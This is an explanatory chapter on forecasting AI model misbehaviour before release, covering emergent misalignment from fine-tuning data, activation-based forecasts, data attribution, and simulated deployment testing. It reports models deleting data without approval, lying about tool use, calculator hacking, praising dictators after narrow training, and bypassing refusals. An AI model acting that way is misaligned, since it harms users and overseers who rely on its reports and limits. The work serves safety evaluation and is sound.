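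OpenAI has reported one comparison between predicted misbehaviour and misbehaviour in employees' use. Its simulation of internal programming work predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting data from cloud storage without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of employees' use then showed increases "of similar magnitude". The system card doesn't give the monitored rates. Some of the replayed conversations came from staff using an unfinished version of Sol, so the prediction was not independent of Sol's own use. Employees' work also differs from the public's. But a developer could publish the same comparison for the models it holds back, and the published results would then include at least some candidates that failed.

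## Can safety be predicted from training data before training?

Before a training run, a developer can't replay conversations with the new model because it doesn't exist yet. The developer has only the training data and the existing model that it would train further, or *fine-tune*, on that data. Reading the data won't always show how the new model will behave, because models sometimes learn much more than their training examples show.

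### Narrow data with broad effects

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the model began praising dictators and recommending crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. This behavior, called emergent misalignment, appeared in 20% of answers to eight questions the researchers had selected and in 6% of answers to a wider set of 48.

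When Betley's team presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared. A reviewer who only checked the code for security holes would have rated both datasets the same, and probably wouldn't have predicted that training on either could lead a model to praise dictators.

The effect extends beyond code. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four open models on subtly bad medical, legal or security answers. The datasets' makers had already removed overtly harmful answers and anything that safety classifiers flagged. The fine-tuned models still gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 17% to 35% of the time, compared with less than 0.5% after fine-tuning on good answers from the same fields.

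A leading explanation is that a language model can write as many kinds of character, and consistently bad advice is evidence of a careless or malicious author. Training on such advice makes the model more likely to write as that kind of character, whatever the subject.

A forecast also has to account for the starting model, because a rule about data that holds for one model may fail for another. Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model, on both versions of the code. The insecure version led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time and the educational version 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, so the harmless framing gave no protection.

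### One forecast for each model, dataset and failure mode

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, built a set of more than 5,000 forecasting questions whose answers they already knew, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes. A typical question is whether GPT-4.1 will become more deceptive if a developer fine-tunes it on 1,000 pieces of flattering business advice. The forecaster answers with a probability.

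Ten of the datasets each show one failure mode in one field. In the finance dataset, for instance, an assistant confidently predicts prices that nobody could know. A language model wrote these examples, and Chen and colleagues kept only those that actually showed the failure but that a safety monitor would probably not flag. Six more datasets contain accurate answers on harmless subjects such as astronomy. The remaining 16 come from two public collections of training conversations, Dolci and UltraChat, and flawed examples make up between 0% and 50% of each dataset.

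Chen and colleagues measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions, 200 for each failure mode. In one question, a user suggests putting all their savings into high-risk investments. Three of the options advise some caution, and the fourth praises the user's instinct. Each model answered every question 20 times, and its score was the share of times it picked the misaligned option.

A failure counts as having "emerged" if the increase after fine-tuning passes two checks. It has to be consistent enough across the 200 questions that chance is an unlikely explanation (p < 0.05). It also has to exceed the drift that harmless fine-tuning causes in the same model. If Δ is the increase, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the increases after training on the six harmless datasets, the second condition is

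Δ > μ + K × σ,

where Chen and colleagues set K for each model so that harmless training would pass no more than 5% of the time.

This outcome records only whether an increase is detectable, however small. In 15% of the cases that counted as emerged after training on datasets other than the harmless ones, the increase was less than one percentage point. A developer therefore can't learn from a correct "yes" forecast how often the behavior will occur in deployment. Picking a bad option from a list is also only a proxy for misbehaving in conversation.

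Chen and colleagues reserved the five most capable models and nine of the datasets for testing, to imitate a developer who has results from older models and is about to train a stronger one. Every test question pairs a reserved model with a reserved dataset. The five models include GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, so they are still well behind the best models of 2026. The failure emerged in 95 of the 426 test questions (22%).

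### Turning a dataset into a probability

Chen and colleagues' forecaster combines four signals, all available before training.

| Signal | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (α) | How often this failure mode emerged in earlier training runs | +0.96 |
| Coherence (γ) | How consistently the data shows this failure mode | −0.50 |
| Spillover (B) | The highest coherence score for any failure mode | +2.40 |
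| Susceptibility (b) | How often the existing model already picks the misaligned option | −0.19 |

Two language models read the data to produce the coherence and spillover scores. GPT-5, as an auditor, samples 100 to 200 of the 1,000 examples, searches for patterns and writes a report of up to 200 words on anything that might corrupt a model. Gemini 2.5 Pro then reads this report and some of the raw examples, and scores how coherently the data pushes a model towards each failure mode. The forecaster averages five such readings.

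A *logistic regression* turns the four signals into a probability. It measures each signal in standard deviations from its average in the training runs, and adds them up using the weights in the table:

z = −1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If every signal is average, z is −1.97 and the probability is 12%. If the data scores one standard deviation above average on both coherence and spillover, the probability rises to 48%. If the failure mode also emerges one standard deviation more often than average, the probability rises to 71%.

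The negative weight on coherence is a side effect of combining two almost identical signals. It doesn't mean that data full of deception makes a model less deceptive. Spillover is the maximum of the coherence scores, and the two have a correlation of 0.97, so the regression can give spillover too much weight and subtract the excess through coherence. When Chen and colleagues removed coherence, the forecasts were just as accurate.

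The large weight on spillover fits findings on emergent misalignment. The worst pattern in a dataset helps predict every failure mode, including ones that don't appear in the examples. The spillover score correlated at 0.79 with the number of failure modes that emerged after training.

### How accurate the forecasts were

*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a forecaster ranks cases. It is the chance that a randomly chosen case where the failure emerged has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case where it did not. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

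| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Four signals combined by logistic regression | 0.801 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four signals | 0.785 |
| Open model fine-tuned on earlier outcomes | 0.682 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, the best of 17 prompted frontier models | 0.653 |
| Each target model forecasting its own behaviour | 0.448 |

The prompted frontier models received 100 training examples, a description of the target model and the rule for deciding whether a failure had emerged. Most did little better than guessing, and some did slightly worse. They improved when they also received information on how weaker models had behaved after training on the same data. For the three forecasters that Chen and colleagues tested this way, AUROC rose from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76. Only a developer who has already trained other models on the dataset would have this information.

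AUROC measures only ranking, so a forecaster with poor calibration can still do well on it. The *Brier score* also penalises poor calibration. This is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the failure emerged and 0 if not, so lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the failure emerges and 0.64 if it doesn't.

The four-signal forecaster, a regression, had a Brier score of 0.134. Always predicting 50% would score 0.25, and always predicting 22%, the base rate of emergence, would score 0.173. The forecaster's error is therefore a little under a quarter lower than that of the base-rate prediction. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same signals, ranked cases almost as well as the regression but scored 0.206, worse than always predicting 22%. The regression's main advantage over Sol was its calibration.

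These figures are less certain than 426 questions would suggest, because the questions come from only 27 fine-tuning runs and six of the nine test datasets are versions of UltraChat. Chen and colleagues give a standard error of about 0.027 for the AUROC, but they calculated it as if the questions were independent, so it is probably too small. When they repeated the exercise with 200 random choices of test models and datasets, AUROC varied between 0.71 and 0.90, with a median of 0.82. The forecaster beat chance throughout that range, but its margin evidently depends on which models and datasets are used for testing.

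### Choosing a training run on a forecast

A developer has to turn the probability into a decision, such as whether to go ahead with a run. On a version of the test in which half of the failures emerged, the four-signal forecaster decided correctly 69.7% of the time. Without the signals, GPT-5.6 Sol was correct 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 was correct 51.0% of the time.

Chen and colleagues' figure of 69.7% is the average of the share of emerging failures that the forecaster flags and the share of other cases that it clears. Suppose both shares are 69.7% and 220 of 1,000 cases are emerging failures, which matches the real base rate of 22%.

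| | Flagged | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Failure would emerge (220) | 153 | 67 |
| Failure would not emerge (780) | 236 | 544 |

About 39% of the flagged cases would show the failure, compared with about 11% of the cleared ones. A developer who cancelled every flagged run would be wrong about three times in five. A flag's likelihood ratio, the measure used earlier for pass-or-fail tests, is only 2.3. Developers would do better to use flags to decide which runs to inspect closely.

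Each of these cases concerns a single failure mode. If a developer needed a run to avoid all 16 failures, and each forecast of no failure had an independent 11% chance of being wrong, at least one failure would emerge about 84% of the time. The true figure should be much lower because failures tend to emerge together from the same bad datasets, but 11% is still the wrong figure for the whole run.

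The overall AUROC, like the 0.91 correlation for replayed conversations, partly reflects how well a forecaster knows which failure modes are common. Using only each failure mode's base rate as the forecast gives an AUROC of 0.713, higher than any prompted frontier model, even though every dataset then gets the same forecast for a given failure mode. When Chen and colleagues compared cases only within a failure mode, the base rate scored exactly 0.5 and the full forecaster scored 0.792.

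Not all of that improvement comes from reading the data. A version with only the base rate and the model's susceptibility, neither of which depends on the dataset, still scored 0.700 within a failure mode. It can do this because the comparisons include different models, and a model that starts with a low rate of misbehaviour has more room for a measurable increase. Chen and colleagues don't report how well the forecaster ranks datasets when both the model and the failure mode stay the same, which is what a developer comparing datasets for one model needs to know.

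The forecaster helps very little in choosing between models to train on the same data. Three of its four signals are identical for every model, and the fourth has a small weight. Chen and colleagues describe their system as mostly an estimate of how hazardous a dataset is. But in their analysis of the training runs, up to 40% of the variation in outcomes, some of it noise, came from particular combinations of model and dataset, which a system like theirs can barely predict.

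A developer can use such a forecaster to screen out the worst of several datasets. When many datasets are similar, the one with the lowest forecast will tend to look safer than it is, because of the winner's curse.

### Removing examples instead of cancelling the run

A warning would be more useful if it also helped the developer find the examples responsible. Chen and colleagues tried this by giving their forecasts to a classifier, a model that reads one example at a time and decides whether to drop it. Their first trial mixed harmless answers, flattering business advice and deliberately poor coding help. The classifier caught 2% of the poor coding examples without the forecasts and 21% with them, so it still missed most of them.

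They then filtered 1,000 real conversations from UltraChat, all of which had passed OpenAI's moderation filter, and fine-tuned several models on what was left. Their method removed 244 conversations. As a check, they also tried removing 244 at random. The figures are the average percentage-point increase in misaligned multiple-choice answers after fine-tuning.

| Model | No filtering | Forecast-based filtering | Random removal |
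|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

Filtering reduced misalignment in all three models, but random removal worked better on GPT-4.1. Random removal also doubled the increase in misalignment for Qwen3.5-4B, although removing a random quarter of the data should make little difference. This suggests that small changes to the data can affect the results as much as filtering does. With filtering, only Qwen3.5-4B improved by clearly more than half a percentage point. Chen and colleagues consider changes of about half a point too small to matter.

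The benefit is even less clear in conversation. Chen and colleagues used a tool called Petri to have GPT-5.5 hold 1,500 conversations of up to 30 turns with each version of GPT-4.1 and grade how concerning its behaviour was, from 1 to 10. The original model averaged 2.82, the version fine-tuned on the unfiltered conversations averaged 2.95, and the version fine-tuned on the filtered ones averaged 2.91. The difference of 0.04 between the two fine-tuned versions is indistinguishable from zero, and in audits of up to ten turns the filtered version did slightly worse than the unfiltered one.

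UltraChat may contain too little bad data for filtering to help much. When Chen and colleagues replaced 10% of it with flattering business advice, filtering cut the increase in misaligned multiple-choice answers by 26% on Qwen3.5-4B and by 59% on Nemotron-3 Super. They didn't report conversation audits for that experiment.

### When the meaning of the data isn't the cause

Chen and colleagues' forecaster depends on a model reading examples and noticing what is wrong with them. The examples may show nothing wrong in cases of *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. A "teacher" model with some trait, such as a preference for a particular animal, generates data with no apparent connection to that trait, like sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on that data can still pick up the trait.

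Other datasets affect a model through their meaning but can still mislead a person who reads them. Betley and colleagues call it *weird generalization* when a model draws an unexpectedly broad lesson from narrow training. Vetter and colleagues note that such data can look harmless and still cause misbehaviour that appears only under certain cues. They also cite an experiment in which training on purely aesthetic preferences caused emergent misalignment.

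A better reader of training data might learn to predict which broad lesson a model will draw from an odd dataset. Subliminal learning needs a different remedy, because no reader can find a trait in a list of numbers whose meaning is unrelated to it. None of Chen and colleagues' 32 datasets tests subliminal learning, so their accuracy figures don't apply to it.

One approach is to measure how the model reacts to the data. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. Researchers can change the model's behaviour by adding a suitable list of numbers, called a *direction*, to the activations.

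Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, run each training example through the model before training and average the activations at the last word or symbol across examples. They then add a multiple of this average to the model's activations while it answers test questions. If the data contains a hidden bias towards some behaviour, that behaviour should become more common in the answers, even without training.

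They tested this on datasets designed to instil a preference, from which people and language models had removed every visible reference to it. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o, when asked to judge the data, detected anything. The new method forecast that Qwen3-14B would name the panda as its favourite animal 25.8% of the time, up from 13.4% before training. The actual rate after training was 30.0%. For Ronald Reagan as favourite leader, the forecast was 22.0% and the actual rate was 98.4%. For New York City as favourite place, the method forecast a rise from 75.8% to 83.0%, but the rate fell to 3.4%.

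The results on safety are weaker. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses to attack prompts, which was 40.75% before training.

| Training data | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions, some about safety | 47.25 | 41.85 |
| Ordinary instructions, none about safety | 52.10 | 44.85 |
| Insecure code | 44.85 | 45.40 |
| Secure code | 45.05 | 47.85 |

The forecasts for ordinary instructions correctly predicted that harmless-looking data would make the model less safe, which Wang and colleagues present as a success. But the forecasts put only two of the six pairs of datasets in the right order. A developer who chose the dataset with the lowest forecast would have trained on insecure code and passed over the dataset that turned out safest. Four datasets with such similar outcomes are hard to rank, though developers will often face choices like that.

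The forecast also depends heavily on the size of the multiple. For the instructions without safety topics, a multiple of 1 gives a forecast of 46.9%, 2 gives 52.1% and 3 gives 1.1%, because the model has begun to produce nonsense. Wang and colleagues tried a range from 0 to 8 and reported the "best result", which in this table appears to mean the highest rate. Since a multiple of 0 leaves the model unchanged, choosing the highest rate will hardly ever forecast a fall.

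### Looking for a bad character

The average used in *From Data to Behavior* contains everything the examples have in common, most of which has nothing to do with safety. Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are directions in a model's activations that correspond to particular traits, such as flattery or a tendency to make things up. A developer can measure how strongly a dataset's activations point along each direction, but has to decide in advance which traits to look for. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) reports that the 2025 work found strong correlations between this measurement and later changes in behaviour.

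Nadaf found such directions by giving Qwen2.5-14B the same response twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once as carefully cautious. The response was identical, so any difference in its activations came from the description of the speaker. When he removed the resulting directions throughout fine-tuning on bad data, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. This is good evidence that the directions matter, although removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the data.

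Nadaf also tried to forecast the effect of training. He calculated the first adjustment that training would make to the model and estimated how far it would shift the model's answers towards misalignment on each of 75 groups of test questions. The estimates correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the shifts that later occurred in training.

The estimates mostly identify which questions are easy to shift, whatever the training data. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment? (2026)* suggests this may be because training affects the answers to a test question more when the untrained model represents that question similarly to the training prompts. Nadaf's measure would have been misleading for choosing between datasets, because it scores ordinary chat as pushing the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than insecure code does.

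Vetter and colleagues searched human-written text for the source of the bad characters. They compared models fine-tuned on bad advice with models fine-tuned on good advice, using *sparse autoencoders*, programs that break activations into many thousands of features. They then picked about 30 features per model that had changed and looked relevant, and strengthened each one in a well-behaved model. About a fifth caused misalignment. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning on bad advice.

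The researchers ranked a million web pages by how strongly each activated these features. The top pages included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and cynical opinion pieces, which a developer might reasonably want to keep out of its training data. Vetter and colleagues then turned the pages into questions and answers, keeping the original wording as far as possible, and fine-tuned models on them. No model gave misaligned answers more than 4.6% of the time, though many answers were incoherent.

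When a language model wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same pages, the rate reached 10.4%, with far fewer incoherent answers. New text inspired by random pages gave 4.0% on the same model. So the subject of the pages mattered, but so did the form of the text or the fact that a model wrote it. A forecast based only on how strongly the data activates a "villain" feature would have raised a false alarm about the original pages. These experiments concern fine-tuning, so such pages may still affect a model when it first learns from the web.

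### Tracing a failure back to its data

Xiao and Aranguri's method starts from a failure that has already happened. The developers of OLMo 2, an open model, published its training data, including 378,341 pairs of responses with one in each pair marked as better. The model refused harmful requests before training on these pairs, but afterwards it sometimes complied if the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". On 120 requests of this kind, the 7-billion-parameter version gave harmful responses 7.63% of the time.

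The researchers averaged the difference in activations between the new harmful responses and the old refusals. For each training pair, they calculated the difference in activations between the preferred and the rejected response, then ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched the average in direction. Many of the top pairs were mistakes in which the preferred response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused it.

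Xiao and Aranguri then retrained the model to check that these pairs were the cause. Removing the top 30,000 cut harmful responses to 2.86%, while removing 30,000 at random left them at 6.67%. Swapping the labels on the top pairs, so that the refusal became the preferred response, cut harmful responses to 1.66% but made the model somewhat worse at mathematics. The activation-based ranking cost about $30 in computing, compared with $500 for having a language model rate how toxic each response was. However, the toxicity ratings worked better when only 3,000 pairs were removed, reducing harmful responses to 3.48%, compared with 5.13% for the activation method.

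This is much stronger evidence of cause than the correlations from other methods, but to get it the developer must already have a model that misbehaves. It can still help in choosing the next run, because a developer that knows what a bad pair looks like in activations could search new data for more of them. Xiao and Aranguri, however, tested only the dataset that had caused the problem.

No study has compared all of these approaches on the same questions. Chen and colleagues couldn't include the method from *From Data to Behavior* because it needs a model's activations, which outsiders can't see in models such as GPT-4.1. A model's developer can see them, so it could combine reading the data with measuring how the model reacts to it.

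### Larger runs and other kinds of training

Chen and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written responses, on datasets of 1,000 examples. Their results may not carry over to much larger datasets. With 1,000 examples, the auditor reads a tenth or more of the data. In a dataset of millions where one example in a thousand is harmful, an auditor that reads 200 examples has only an 18% chance of seeing a harmful one.

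Vetter and colleagues did not test *reinforcement learning*, in which a model generates responses and training rewards the good ones. They cite several studies in which it caused emergent misalignment, in some cases with rewards that seemed harmless. The developer can't read the responses before training because the model hasn't written them yet. A forecaster would have to guess from the tasks and scoring rules which shortcuts the model will discover.

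The benchmark doesn't cover pretraining either, the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. The susceptibility signal would be unavailable there because there is no earlier version of the model to question. Chen and colleagues suggest forecasting from early checkpoints instead, which would let a developer stop a bad run partway through.

A developer hardly needs a forecast at the scale of these experiments. In Wang and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on the panda data took 42 minutes on one processor and the forecast took seven and a half, so a developer could easily train the model and test it instead. Forecasts would save far more on training runs that cost millions of dollars, but the published accuracy figures come from cheap runs.

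## How closely must the test resemble deployment?

A developer who has already trained a candidate model can test it directly instead of forecasting its behavior from the training data, but the test prompts will still differ from what users send. How much this matters depends on the decision. A crude test may be enough to choose between two models, but even a very small mismatch can make a forecast of a rare failure badly wrong.

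### How the mix of inputs can reverse a ranking

The deployment rate is the average of a model's failure rates on each kind of input, weighted by how common that kind is in real use. Suppose every request is either risky or ordinary, and two models have these invented failure rates.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Risky requests | 2% | 0.5% |
| Ordinary requests | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Test with an even mix | 1.05% | 0.5% |
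| Deployment with 1% risky requests | 0.119% | 0.5% |

A fails about twice as often as B in the test but would fail about a quarter as often in deployment, and the only difference is how the two kinds of request are weighted. The developer doesn't need to know the deployment weights precisely, because A has the lower failure rate whenever fewer than about 21% of requests are risky. If one model did better on both kinds of request, it would have the lower overall rate under any weights. It therefore helps to look at the rates for each kind of request before combining them.

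These rates measure how often failures happen, not how much harm they do. If 1% of requests are risky, and a failure on a risky request does more than about 26 times as much harm as a failure on an ordinary one, B is the better choice after all.

### Reweighting published scores

Yu and colleagues applied the base-rate correction described earlier to 20 models. They took refusal rates from AIR 2024, a public test, and weights from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. In WildChat, 5.93% of queries concerned sexual content, 0.79% violence or extremism, 0.14% hate and 0.05% self-harm.

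They conclude that reweighting leaves the ranking of models unchanged. This must hold within one category, where reweighting multiplies every model's failure rate by the same number, but it may not hold for the total. Adding up their figures for the four categories reverses the order of Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta.

| | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average refusal rate, four categories | 85.1% | 82.9% |
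| Failures per 1,000 queries, sexual content | 18.5 | 11.7 |
| Failures per 1,000 queries, other three categories | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Total failures per 1,000 queries | 20.0 | 13.7 |

Claude 3 Opus refuses more often on average but less often on sexual content. Sexual content carries 86% of the weight, so the weighted total is almost entirely a test of that category.

Reweighting corrects the proportions of the categories but not the prompts inside them. Real requests for sexual content may be much milder than the test's, or use different wording, and a model could refuse one kind but not the other. Requests outside the four categories get no weight, so the total leaves out failures in ordinary work, such as inventing a tool's output. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat is a biased sample and present their figures as an illustration, not a precise estimate of risk.

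The weights can also include factors unrelated to the model's behaviour. For example, Yu and colleagues tested chatbots on mental-health conversations with simulated American teenagers. They estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol's "potential-harm burden" in conversations about suicide attempts was about 14 times that of Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model. But the same share of both models' responses, 12.5%, fell below the "good" standard. Most of the gap comes from the assumption that 59% of these teenagers use ChatGPT and only 3% use Claude. Sol's burden per estimated conversation is about a third lower than Claude's.

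A public health agency might well want the total, since it cares how many teenagers get a bad answer, but a developer choosing which candidate to release should assume the same users for every candidate.

### Why a small difference guarantees little

If the test's mix of inputs is nearly the same as the real one, it seems that the test result should be nearly right. The standard measure of the difference between two mixes is the *total variation distance*,

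TV = ½ × Σ |p(s) − q(s)|,

where p(s) and q(s) are the shares of inputs of kind *s* in deployment and in the test. TV is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with nothing in common. If the model would respond to each kind of input in the same way in both settings, the deployment rate and the test result can differ by at most TV.

Two mixes at a distance of 0.01 overlap by 99%, but the failure rate can still be off by 0.01, which is 1,000 cases per 100,000. The most common failure in OpenAI's study of GPT-5.4 occurred 322 times per 100,000 responses, so an error of this size would be more than three times as large as any rate in the study.

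Suppose a test covers everything users do except for a new kind of task that makes up 1% of deployment. The model fails on 10 in 100,000 familiar inputs and on all the new tasks. The predicted failure rate is 10 per 100,000, but the real rate is about 1,010. To guarantee an error of no more than 5 per 100,000, the developer would need a distance of at most 0.00005 between the test and deployment. Nobody could confirm a distance that small between two collections of conversations, because almost every conversation is unique.

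A model that always fails on some kind of input is an extreme case. If the developer knew that the failure rate never exceeded 1% on any kind of input, the error at a distance of 0.01 would be at most 10 per 100,000. Knowing how often the model can fail on unusual inputs is therefore as valuable as making the test more realistic.

A more useful guarantee for rare failures requires that no kind of input be more than *k* times as common in deployment as in the test. The failure rate in deployment is then at most *k* times the rate in the test. If *k* is 3 and the test finds 10 failures per 100,000 inputs, deployment will have at most 30 per 100,000, apart from sampling error. Replaying recent conversations probably comes close to meeting this condition for existing uses of the product, but it can't meet it for new uses, because any kind of input missing from the test makes *k* infinite.

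### Where OpenAI's forecasts lost accuracy

OpenAI's forecasts could be wrong because users brought different conversations to the new model or because the simulation didn't reproduce the live product. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by running the simulation again after the release, this time on the new model's own conversations. If F_old is the original forecast, F_own is the rate from the new run and D is the real rate, then

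F_old / D = (F_old / F_own) × (F_own / D).

F_old / F_own is the error from using the old model's prefixes, and F_own / D is the error from the simulated environment. These errors can partly cancel. If the environment halves the rate and the old prefixes raise it by half, the forecast is 75% of the real rate, which makes the simulation look more accurate than either part of it is.

For GPT-5.4, most of the largest errors came from the test environment. The worst forecast was wrong by a factor of 21, and Williams and colleagues calculate that a perfect environment would have reduced the worst error to a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging, because a developer can improve the test environment but can't obtain conversations that haven't happened yet.

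But the paper's figures for GPT-5.2 suggest a different split. The table gives bad responses per 100,000, assuming, as seems likely, that the simulated rates for GPT-5.2 in the later comparison with GPT-5.4 came from GPT-5.2's own conversations.

| Failure mode | GPT-5.2 on GPT-5.1's conversations | GPT-5.2 on its own conversations | GPT-5.2, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 6.2 | 26.2 | 24.9 |
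| Sexual content | 37.8 | 100.3 | 88.7 |
| Harassment | 29.2 | 37.6 | 56.0 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 22.3 | 19.7 | 13.2 |

The prefixes caused a larger error than the environment for seven of the nine kinds of disallowed content with published figures. The median error was a factor of 1.7 from the prefixes and 1.2 from the environment. For violent wrongdoing, changing the prefixes changed the simulated rate by a factor of four, while the environment error was about 5%.

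Some of these rates are based on only a few bad responses, and a change in the simulation software between the two runs might explain part of the apparent prefix error. Still, it is too early to conclude from GPT-5.4 that old conversations are a minor problem. The models were also all successive versions of the same chat product, and Williams and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence about a model that suddenly gains major new abilities to act.

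### Which weeks to replay

Conversations also change while a single model is deployed. Williams and colleagues tracked the weekly rate of each failure mode and found that it typically varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although the largest changes came between models.

These weekly figures don't isolate changes in what users do, because OpenAI also updated its system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, during the same periods. Chance must also explain some of the variation. The 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations cover a little over seven weeks, or about 27,000 a week. A failure with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would therefore occur about three times in an average week, and it would be normal to see one case or five in a given week.

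Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period, hoping for broader coverage and less sensitivity to the season. They now think the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts. The choice of weeks matters less for ranking candidates, provided the developer replays the same conversations with each candidate.

### What outside researchers lose

Outside researchers don't have access to a company's recent traffic. To measure how much this hinders them, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write the last response in 100,000 WildChat conversations. WildChat's creators collected the dataset in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their conversations released. Its users and their requests may therefore differ from ChatGPT's in 2026.

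On average, forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent OpenAI traffic. The gap is statistically significant (p = 0.00014) but smaller than one might expect from such old conversations. WildChat seems good enough for a rough idea of which failures are common.

Replaying WildChat conversations is much less useful for choosing between models. The replays correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure in 63.9% of comparisons, when guessing would be right half the time. This is a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, in the terms used earlier for pass-or-fail tests.

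WildChat consists entirely of ChatGPT conversations, so it may be a better guide to OpenAI's models than to other companies'. Nobody has yet compared replays of these conversations with real outcomes at another company, or found public data that can stand in for the long programming jobs people now give to agents.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. OpenAI's graders read this reasoning when they look for deception and other misaligned behaviour. On WildChat, the average error for these failure modes was a factor of 2.5 with the reasoning and 3.1 without it. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.115), but the study tracked only about nine such failure modes, so it could easily have missed a real loss of accuracy.

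How much the model's reasoning helps a grader presumably depends on the failure mode. A grader can see from the response alone that a model claims to have visited a restaurant. But OpenAI counts a false statement as a "fabricated fact" only if the model's reasoning indicates that the statement isn't true. Without the reasoning, the grader can't distinguish a fabricated fact from an honest mistake.

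### Simulating the tools

Ordinary chat is easier to simulate than the work of a programming agent. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a single job, and each result depends on files, servers and accounts outside the conversation. The developer can rarely reconstruct all of these as they were. The developer could avoid this problem by letting an unreleased candidate act on the live systems, but the candidate might then cause the damage the developer is trying to predict.

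Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model stand in for the tools. Whenever the candidate issues a command, this tool simulator writes the output that the real tool might have returned. They tried it on about 120,000 jobs that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, all with a complete record of the code at the time. The simulator had four aids:

- the record of the original job, so that the same command can get the same result
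- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated environment where the simulator can run commands
- a searchable database of tool calls and results from other jobs
- read-only access to network services, to look up what a request would probably have returned

The record of the original job also lets the simulator reproduce temporary faults, such as a lost connection. This matters because models often misbehave when a tool fails unexpectedly.

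To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge model the beginning of a job and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and asked it which was real. When the simulator had no aids, the judge picked the simulated continuation as real only 11.6% of the time. With all four aids, it did so 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing. Each aid the researchers tested helped on its own, and the benefits appeared to add up.

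That is a large improvement, but the judge and the simulator were both based on GPT-5.4 and may share blind spots. A simulated response can also look realistic and still be wrong. Suppose the candidate tries to delete a shared file that the live system would have refused to delete. If the simulator reports that the deletion succeeded, the run looks ordinary, but the developer never learns whether the candidate would have tried to get around the refusal.

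A more direct check is to compare rates of misbehaviour in simulated and real jobs. When Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on its own earlier jobs with simulated tools, it misbehaved at rates similar to the real ones. This is good evidence that the simulation is realistic, but only for a model whose real jobs were available to the simulator. Records of those jobs are less helpful when a candidate does a job differently from its predecessor, so the simulation may be least accurate for the candidates whose behaviour has changed the most.

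### When can one model's evidence serve for another?

Developers often release models that closely resemble one they have already assessed, such as a smaller and cheaper version. They could save a lot of work by relying on the evidence for the older model, known as the *reference model*. If *r* is the reference model and *c* is the new candidate, the difference between their deployment rates is

D(c) − D(r) = Σ [p_c(s) − p_r(s)] × m(r, s) + Σ p_c(s) × [m(c, s) − m(r, s)].

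Here p differs because people use the new model for other things, and m differs because the new model responds differently to the same input. Similar test scores are evidence only about m, and only for the inputs in the test.

OpenAI's previous-rate baseline used the same shortcut, and it failed to predict that the rates of lying about tools and calculator hacking would both triple between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Even successive models from one company can therefore differ greatly in how often they fail in a particular way.

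European rules include a formal version of the shortcut. The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* presents a voluntary code, published in July 2025, that providers can follow to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, and xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, which applies to models with "systemic risk". When the code came out, this meant models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to *How to Comply with the AI Act* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

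*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets no numerical standard for how closely a test must resemble deployment. Providers have to show that their results can serve as a proxy for behaviour outside the test, for example by documenting how the test environment differs from the real world. The tests must also match how providers expect people to use the model, including its access to tools.

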